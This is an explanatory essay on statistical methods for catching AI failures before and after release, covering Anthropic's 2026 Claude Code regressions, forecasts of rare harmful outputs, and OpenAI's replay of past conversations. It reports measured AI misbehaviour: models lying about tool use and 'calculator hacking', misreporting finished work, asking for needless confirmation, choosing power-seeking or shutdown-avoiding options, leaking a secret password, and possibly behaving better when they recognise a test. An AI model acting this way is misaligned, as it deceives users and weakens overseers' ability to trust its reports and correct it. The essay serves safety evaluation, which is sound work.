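Here m is the number of requests from each user, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two requests from the same user. The design effect is 1 when the requests are independent (ρ = 0) and m when all of a user's requests succeed or fail together (ρ = 1). Dividing the number of requests by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent requests.

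With 20 requests per user and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so a group of 80,700 requests provides as much information as about 27,800 independent ones. To detect the rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, the company needs about 234,000 requests in each group, from 11,700 users. Each extra request from the same user adds less information, and at a ρ of 0.1, a thousand users can never provide more information than 10,000 independent requests, however many each of them sends.

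Engineers who ignore clustering also get more false alarms. With a design effect of 2.9, the true standard error is 1.7 times the one they calculate, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 25%. This applies when all of a user's requests go to the same version, which is usually necessary for the product to behave consistently.

The correlation can be high in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, examines a reading test for language models with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages triples the standard error, so the test gives about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), AI models attempted each programming task 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so the 13 attempts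 gave about as much information as one to five independent ones.

To reduce the problem, a company can put more users in the canary group and count fewer requests from each. But some faults appear only late in a long session, and for those each user has to stay in the test longer. Reliability engineers face the same choice between more units and more hours with early failures and wear-out.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

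In April 2026 Anthropic explained another period of complaints, this time about Claude Code, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced the complaints to three changes in the software around its models and servers, and said the models and servers themselves were sound. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude does before it answers, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits for most tasks, and it judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Because the tests had already detected the drop in quality, a larger canary group would have helped only by showing earlier how much users minded it.

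The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead it deleted the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

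This fault appears only in sessions that someone leaves for an hour and then resumes. Suppose that 2% of sessions are resumed this way, and that the bug raises the complaint rate in those sessions from 2% to 10%. The rate over all sessions then rises only from 2.0% to 2.16%, which takes about 125,000 sessions in each group to detect. If engineers count only the resumed sessions, they need about 135 in each group, or about 6,750 sessions of all kinds. They can do this only if they know which context to look at. If they check dozens of possible contexts, they face the problem that Zhang and colleagues describe, in which either a sound release often fails at least one check or the checks are too weak to find much.

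Anthropic's staff were also a poor sample of its users. An internal experiment and a change in how the program displayed reasoning made the bug hard to reproduce. The display change hid the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that staff were also using different builds from the public. Boeing's estimate had a similar weakness, because it relied on the good record of industrial battery cells that were used under different conditions.

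The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to Claude to keep its text short. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two different models. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

A drop of this size is easy to miss even with a suitable test. If it means a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, and the two versions disagree on 10% of tasks, an evaluation needs about 870 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. One with 164 tasks, the size of a widely used coding test, would detect it only 23% of the time. The wider search can instead produce false alarms, because among 20 evaluations of a harmless instruction, one is likely to show a significant change by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation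 here because the drop appeared in both models, and removing one instruction would do little harm if the engineers were wrong.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic could confirm it. InfoQ describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls (individual actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had become quicker to edit files without studying them first. InfoQ says the symptoms closely match Anthropic's explanation, though the company has not confirmed every claim. InfoQ does not say how many people the sessions came from. If they came from one team, the large number of tool calls is much weaker evidence about other users than it seems.

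Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version. For any change that might reduce quality, it will also run more evaluations, release the change gradually and add a "soak period" of limited use before wider release. A soak period of a few days, unlike a test of a few hours, would give people time to leave sessions and come back to them. The first two changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, so comparing complaints before and after one date could not separate their effects. A gradual release can separate them if each change has its own randomly chosen comparison group.

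## Forecasting rare AI outputs from small tests

A canary group of 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of including a harmful answer that occurs once in a million requests, but a service with ten million requests a day would give about ten such answers daily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, describe a way to learn more from a small test. They measure how close each query comes to causing a failure and extrapolate from the worst queries, rather than counting failures. Takata's engineers could likewise measure how far the propellant had swollen instead of waiting for an inflator to burst.

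### Elicitation probability

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 49 times and answer it on the fiftieth. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a single answer to it shows a given behaviour. The simplest way to estimate it is to send the query many times and calculate the fraction of answers that show the behaviour.

If a model refuses 100 harmful requests, each sent once, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on its compliance rate for such requests. The bound is the same whether the model almost never complies with any of them or complies with one of them 20% of the time. Elicitation probabilities, the chances that individual requests get the model to comply, distinguish these two cases even if the test contains no failure.

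Repeated sampling can reveal harmful answers that a single answer per request misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

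Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from elicitation probabilities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries a model will receive. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers every query once. It can be high even if every query has a low elicitation probability. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the aggregate risk is 63%.

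### Extending the line

The method starts by estimating the elicitation probability p of every query in the test and converting it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Jones and colleagues keep only the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of m queries, the i-th highest score has a rarity of about i/(m + 1), according to Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, who worked this out from a published graph. The next step is to fit a straight line by least squares:

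ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ shows that one query in n will exceed a score of −(ln n + b)/a. Because the score contains two logarithms, a straight line means each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of about 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 2%. The values of −ln p at these thresholds are 6.91 and 3.91, so a tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by 0.566. Repeating the multiplication for each further tenfold increase extends the forecast beyond the test.

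| One query in | −ln p | Elicitation probability of at least | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1,000 | 3.91 | 2% | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.22 | 11% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.71 | 49% | forecast |

The line reaches a 50% chance of the harmful answer at about one query in 1.1 million. Among ten million queries, a developer should therefore expect about nine that produce the harmful answer at least half the time, although the worst query in the test produced it about once in 50 tries.

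The forecast depends heavily on the highest scores. If the 2% in this example had been 1%, the forecast for one query in a million would have been 26% instead of 49%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### Why the tail might be straight

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem says that under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, follows one of three types of curve, whatever distribution the draws come from. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that falls off exponentially:

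share above x ≈ exp(−(x − μ)/s)

Here μ sets the curve's position and s sets its width. Taking the logarithm gives a straight line in x, which Jones and colleagues fit.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three curves applies to elicitation scores. Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the average error falls in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. They expect a similar law for elicitation because searching through more queries for a bad answer is also a kind of optimization. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but experiments are needed to show whether it fits.

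The fit is closely related to the Weibull formula for lead units. The age at which the first of n units fails shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/β), and so does −ln p for the worst of n queries. The factor of 0.566 corresponds to a β of about 4. Pratt & Whitney's engineers could often take β from earlier failures of similar parts, but here it has to be estimated from the ten worst queries in a single test.

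### Experiments on harmful requests and power-seeking

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological hazards. For each one, they had a language model write 100,000 different requests. They split these at random into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and checked how well each test set predicted the worst request in its deployment set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

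To avoid sampling millions of answers, they mostly calculated the probability that a model would give one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They compared their forecasts with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, not just the highest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

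| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful requests: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful requests: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Larger tests reduced the error from about 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000, but hardly improved the baseline. The line underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared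 with 72% for the baseline.

Most of these probabilities were tiny, because a model can phrase a harmful answer in many ways and will rarely choose one exact sentence. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sent each of 10,000 requests 100 times, or 500 times when few requests had drawn anything useful, and counted the answers that contained a key term. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test gave an error of 0.47, a factor of three. When the worst query's probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, the line predicted the rise 75% of the time. That figure doesn't count false alarms. The deployment sets had at most 10,000 queries, so most forecasts reached one or two orders of magnitude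 beyond the test.

For misaligned actions, the researchers kept the questions fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 multiple-choice questions that gave it a chance to gain power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that it picked the misaligned option.

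The error of 0.06 is low partly because many of these probabilities were already high in the test, which left little room for error. When no system prompt in the test had reached 50%, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well at predicting the average tendency over ten questions. A model's answer to a two-option question may also be weak evidence of what it would do in an open-ended task.

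The forecasts can also help choose between two ways to search for failures. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether, on a fixed budget, many requests written by a cheap model or fewer written by an expensive one would turn up a worse query. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

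In all these experiments, deployment was at most about 1,000 times larger than the test. For a model that receives a billion queries, deployment is a million times larger than a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but they could not check this without generating the billion queries.

### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast error into three parts, one of which is luck in the test set. The method treats the highest score among 1,000 queries as one that about one query in 1,000 exceeds, but there is a 28% chance that fewer than one in 3,000 do. This luck makes the forecast slightly too high on average. It affects every model in the same way, and improving the model cannot remove it.

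The second part comes from the shape of the tail. The forecast is too low if the scores rise faster than a straight line as queries get rarer, and too high if they level off. Ten points from one test are usually too few to tell which is happening. The third part comes from rare kinds of query that occur in deployment but are missing from the test set.

They then tried the method on real messages to chatbots that a filter had marked as toxic. They scored each message by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set. In the earlier experiments, one model had written all the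 requests for a given substance from the same instructions, so those requests were probably more alike than real messages.

They keep the forecasting method and fine-tune the model so that the line from a small test predicts its worst results on a larger set. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to trick it. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. A gentler version of the training, which barely changed the model, cut the error on toxic messages by a factor of about three.

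Training a model on its risk score could teach it to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies and found 388 leaks from the original model and none from the trained one. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

### A new kind of query

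Suppose that in the worked example, one query in 10,000 contains a trick that gets a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line predicts that only one query in 1.1 million will draw the harmful answer half the time. That forecast is too low by a factor of 110, though it may be accurate for ordinary queries. The Navy's sample of early F/A-18s had the same weakness if a later model had a different fitting.

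Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and they didn't test what happens otherwise. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this in the password game. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that, with enough queries, two sets of queries can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases.

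Ordinary rewording can change the risk that a model answers a request harmfully. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request, about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of answering harmfully of about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

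They also used about 30% of the rewordings as a test set to forecast the worst case among the rest, the deployment set, and the forecast was accurate. This forecast was much easier, because the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large. They also split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both sets and the deployment set contained hardly anything new.

After release, a company can keep scoring live queries and refit the line, as Jones and colleagues suggest. This would eventually reveal a new kind of query, but a company that scores 1,000 live queries a day would need about a month to have a 95% chance of scoring one that uses the trick from the example. People who find a trick that works may also tell others, so it could become more common before the company finds the first case. A company that knows which new kinds of query to expect can test them separately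 and weight the results by how common each kind is likely to be.

### Measuring small probabilities

The method needs a judge, usually another language model, that reliably classifies answers as harmful or harmless. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, every query will appear to have an elicitation probability of at least about 0.1%, which hides any smaller probabilities. Random misses matter less, since missing half of the harmful answers only halves the estimates. But more sampling won't reveal a kind of harm that the judge always misses, just as repeating the same inspection won't find cracks hidden behind a fitting.

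Measuring small probabilities also takes many sampled answers per query. Because the line uses only the ten highest scores, Jones and colleagues suggest that engineers stop sampling a query early if its score is unlikely to be among them.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and then correct for the change. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. This matches the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 plain samples would have only a 5% chance of including any harmful answers. But the comparison used 10,000 plain samples per query, which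 is too small to confirm the lowest estimates, some of which were below one in a billion. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its estimates of elicitation probabilities as inputs to the forecast of Jones and colleagues. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for the same problem that works without access to a model's internals and also identifies which types of prompt cause the most severe behaviour.

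### PosteriorBench

Engineers also want to read examples of a rare failure, since an estimated rate doesn't show what goes wrong. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of building a sampler, an altered version of a model that shows a chosen behaviour often, with responses that otherwise resemble those the original gives when it shows that behaviour. To see what real examples look like, the researchers drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. They used simple text rules to label the billion responses for seven behaviours, such as swearing or inserting a Chinese character into an English answer. From these they chose 21 tasks, in which the original model shows the behaviour at rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

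A sampler must show the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses and cost at most twice as much per response as the original model. Xun and colleagues then check whether its examples are realistic and cover the full range of real ones.

None of the methods both worked with few responses and reproduced the rare behaviour accurately. Writing a system prompt that asks for the behaviour, or adding a "steering" signal to the model's internal activity, works with fewer responses but stops improving after about 100,000. Fine-tuning the model on real examples keeps improving and matches them after about a million responses, most of which are used to find the examples by plain sampling. In one task, the model occasionally swore while explaining a slang phrase. A sampler built from a system prompt swore at the user instead, and a steered model produced mostly gibberish.

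These weaknesses also make estimates of how often a behaviour occurs less accurate. Xun and colleagues used the samplers for importance sampling, with 960 responses from each. The best prompt-based methods were wrong by a factor of 20 to 90 on average, usually because they underestimated the rate. Fine-tuning with its largest budget was wrong by a factor of about four.

Plain sampling would estimate rates better on these tasks. A million responses would include about ten cases of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000, enough to estimate its rate to within about a third. The samplers that use less compute are still useful for finding examples, since 20,000 plain samples have only an 18% chance of including at least one. Building a sampler to estimate rates is worthwhile only for behaviours much rarer than those in the benchmark, and it would have to raise their natural rate by an even larger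 factor without distorting the examples.

Steering passed the 10% threshold on 12 of the 21 tasks and failed every time on the other nine. Whether it worked depended more on the type of behaviour than on how rare the behaviour was. This may partly explain why these results differ from those of Angell and colleagues, who also used steering but studied harmful answers, sycophancy and made-up facts.

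Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviours that only another language model could judge: encouraging a user to commit suicide and claiming to have a human body. All the methods did worse on both, although the small model showed these behaviours about 2 and 9 times in 10,000 responses, respectively. Responses in these tests were up to 2,048 tokens long instead of 50, which gives a sampler more chances to depart from the original model.

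## Replaying past conversations to find defects before an AI model's release

Forecasts from a small test go wrong when the test queries differ from what users send. OpenAI reduces this problem by testing its unreleased models on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called Deployment Simulation.

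The researchers start with past conversations with an earlier model. They pick user messages at random, delete everything after each one, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. For each listed kind, a grader model counts the replies that show it, and their share of all the replies is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same graders on its real replies and compare the two rates.

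A canary group reveals a fault only after some users have run into it, so companies keep the group small. Replayed replies don't reach users, so a developer can replay as many conversations as its data and computing power allow. The conversations are also a random sample of recent use, unlike the Navy's sample of its most worn aircraft. If 1% of users write in Thai, about 1% of the replayed conversations will be in Thai. Williams and colleagues argue that finding faults before release therefore depends largely on replaying enough conversations and having an audit that notices the faults in them. This holds only if people use the new model much as they used the old one and the replay reproduces the conditions of real use.

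Replay also avoids the risk that a language model, unlike a pump or an aircraft, will recognise a test and behave better than it would with users. GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional test sets, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task.

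The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts in early March 2026, around the release, and a revised set on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the revised forecasts are blind, though they came after the release.

The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies.

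| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.4's five largest errors were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates.

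The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult user requests that had made earlier models misbehave. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one release to the next, replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for replay's success rate extends down to 64%. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were about extremist content, where no model gave an unsafe reply in the test, so it predicted no change. Counting small changes too, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

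The 92% resembles statistical power because it applies to behaviours that actually changed a lot. Before a release, a developer knows only the forecast. Based on the paper's rounded rates, replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases. The direction was right in ten of those 12, and the actual change was at least 1.5-fold in seven.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts did not on average beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the K cases found in N real replies:

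score = −(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N

A lower score means that the outcome was less surprising under the forecast. Replay had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the claim that it was better). Common behaviours dominate this average. Replay gained a lot on lying about tools but lost about as much on fabricated facts, and lost more on calculator hacking. Gains and losses on the other 17 behaviours nearly cancelled out.

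The average also depended on one mistake, in which the researchers registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With the wrong figure, replay seemed slightly better than assuming no change, but correcting it reversed the result. Replay beat the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This difference is partly to be expected, because assuming no change is nearly right when a rate hardly changes.

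OpenAI had already used an early version of the replay when it released GPT-5.4 Thinking. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) predicted harassment in about 47 of every 100,000 replies and called "very significant increases" in bad behaviour unlikely, without giving a threshold for "very significant". The rate in use was 63 per 100,000. Five of the 20 behaviours had more than doubled since GPT-5.2, although the most common of those five occurred in only about 0.2% of replies.

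### How rare a new fault can be

The researchers also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies. To test this, they audited about 700,000 real conversations after the release. The threshold describes what that audit could find, so it doesn't apply to the replay before release.

By the rule of three, 700,000 conversations without a case would put the rate below 0.0004%, or 1 in 233,000. The registered threshold is nearly seven times higher, for two reasons. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would be certain to notice a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten different new faults, and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. Each fault could then have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times:

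P(fewer than 10 cases in N replies) ≤ 0.05 / 10

This requires an average of 20 cases, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.0029%, or 1 in 35,000.

OpenAI's announcement *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a different limit, warning that replay can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI doesn't explain the figure, but it matches the size of the sample, about 200,000 conversations, that the researchers took from each of the three earlier models. A fault at that rate would appear once on average in such a sample, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

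The table gives the lowest rate that meets each standard, for both sample sizes.

| Standard | 200,000 replies | 700,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| One case on average | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 95% chance of at least one case (rule of three) | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 233,000 |
| 95% chance of at least ten cases | 1 in 12,700 | 1 in 44,600 |
| The registered standard, with up to ten new faults | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 35,000 |

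The GPT-5.4 forecasts came from replaying GPT-5.2 conversations, so the left-hand column applies before release. On a service that sends ten million replies a day, a new fault could occur almost 1,000 times a day and still fall short of the registered standard. To find rarer faults, the researchers suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the skew this causes, but they have not tried this yet.

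The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. This is evidence against a fault more common than 1 in 35,000 only if the audit is as sensitive as the researchers assumed. If it detects each case only one time in ten, and detecting one case is enough to find the fault, a fault with 20 cases on average would escape 14% of the time instead of 0.5%.

Grader errors are harder to spot because the same graders produce both the forecast and the rate after release. If they miss half the cases of some behaviour, both numbers are half of what they should be and the forecast still looks accurate. Some categories, such as whether the model knew that a claim was false, also depend on the model's written reasoning. If future models reason less openly, the graders will miss more of these cases.

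### Calculator hacking

The audit's sensitivity has had one real test. GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues later ran the audit on replayed GPT-5.1 replies and concluded that it would have found the fault before release. They call this limited evidence because the fault was fairly common.

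The same behaviour produced the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times the prediction. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

Bad luck in the sample cannot explain this. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three cases in 200,000 replies, but at the real rate there should have been about 70. The conversations came from GPT-5.2's users, who may have asked for different things, or the replay may not have reproduced the conditions in which GPT-5.4 really runs. To separate these explanations, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. The error then splits into two parts:

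forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations / real rate)

The part in the left-hand brackets is the effect of using older conversations, which was at most a factor of about 2.5 for all 20 behaviours. The simulated environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the miss on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues think this was mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT users, a problem they say they have since fixed.

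A larger sample would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. GS Yuasa's nail test on the Boeing 787 battery had the same weakness. Replay might also have missed Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, because replayed requests do not necessarily pass through the servers that handle real ones.

A developer could try to correct the forecasts by replaying the current model's conversations with that same model, then multiplying the new model's forecast by the ratio of the current model's known rate to its replayed rate. For harassment, this would have raised the forecast from 36.5 to about 54, closer to the real 63.4. But across the nine content categories for which the paper gives the necessary rates, the correction would have improved four forecasts and worsened four. The simulation errors evidently differ from one model to the next.

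### What a single reply leaves out

In each replayed conversation, the new model writes one reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. Replay is therefore like running a very large number of lead units for one cycle each. It works well for faults that can occur at any point, but it cannot reveal a fault that appears only after the new model has written ten replies in a row, however many conversations the developer replays. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 was of this second kind.

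Williams and colleagues report that simulating several replies in a row did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. The GPT-5.4 comparison supports this for the behaviours they track. GPT-5.4's real conversations contain its own earlier replies, so if misbehaviour built up during a conversation, replaying them should have given much higher rates than replaying GPT-5.2's. The rates never differed by more than a factor of about 2.5. This is little evidence about new faults, or about coding sessions that last for hours, since the sample contained only ChatGPT conversations.

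OpenAI tests long conversations separately. For mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, it uses simulated users that respond to what the model writes, and it grades every model reply instead of only the last.

Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay, because an AI agent working on code may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which can depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment, the researchers replayed about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents, replacing GPT-5.4, the model the agents were based on, with GPT-5.5. Another language model simulated the response to each tool call, using the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network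 services.

A GPT-5.4 judge then tried to pick the real ending from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. The simulator also ran on GPT-5.4, so the two may miss the same flaws. A better check is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at roughly the real rates when it replayed its own sessions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories of this test.

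Past conversations also cannot contain requests that people make only because the new model can do something new. Use varies over time even without a new model. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions explain some of this. The researchers drew their conversations from a period of several weeks, and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

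### A test with public conversations

Outside evaluators cannot see ChatGPT's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the collectors publish their conversations without names.

Five OpenAI models rewrote the last reply in each of about 100,000 sampled conversations. By the rule of three, a fault that occurs in 0.003% of replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample this size. This matches the registered threshold for GPT-5.4 only by coincidence, since that threshold requires ten cases in 700,000 conversations.

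For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations were much older than the defect.

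Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, such as misreporting finished work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. Outside evaluators cannot read a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0 and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

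Evaluators can use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. The WildChat replies may show the same serious misbehaviour that Petri looks for, or both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Another OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking, but the two judges could share that preference.

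With 10,000 replies from each model, the comparison can measure only fairly common faults. If one model has a fault that occurs once in 10,000 replies and the other doesn't have it, the counts will often be one and zero.
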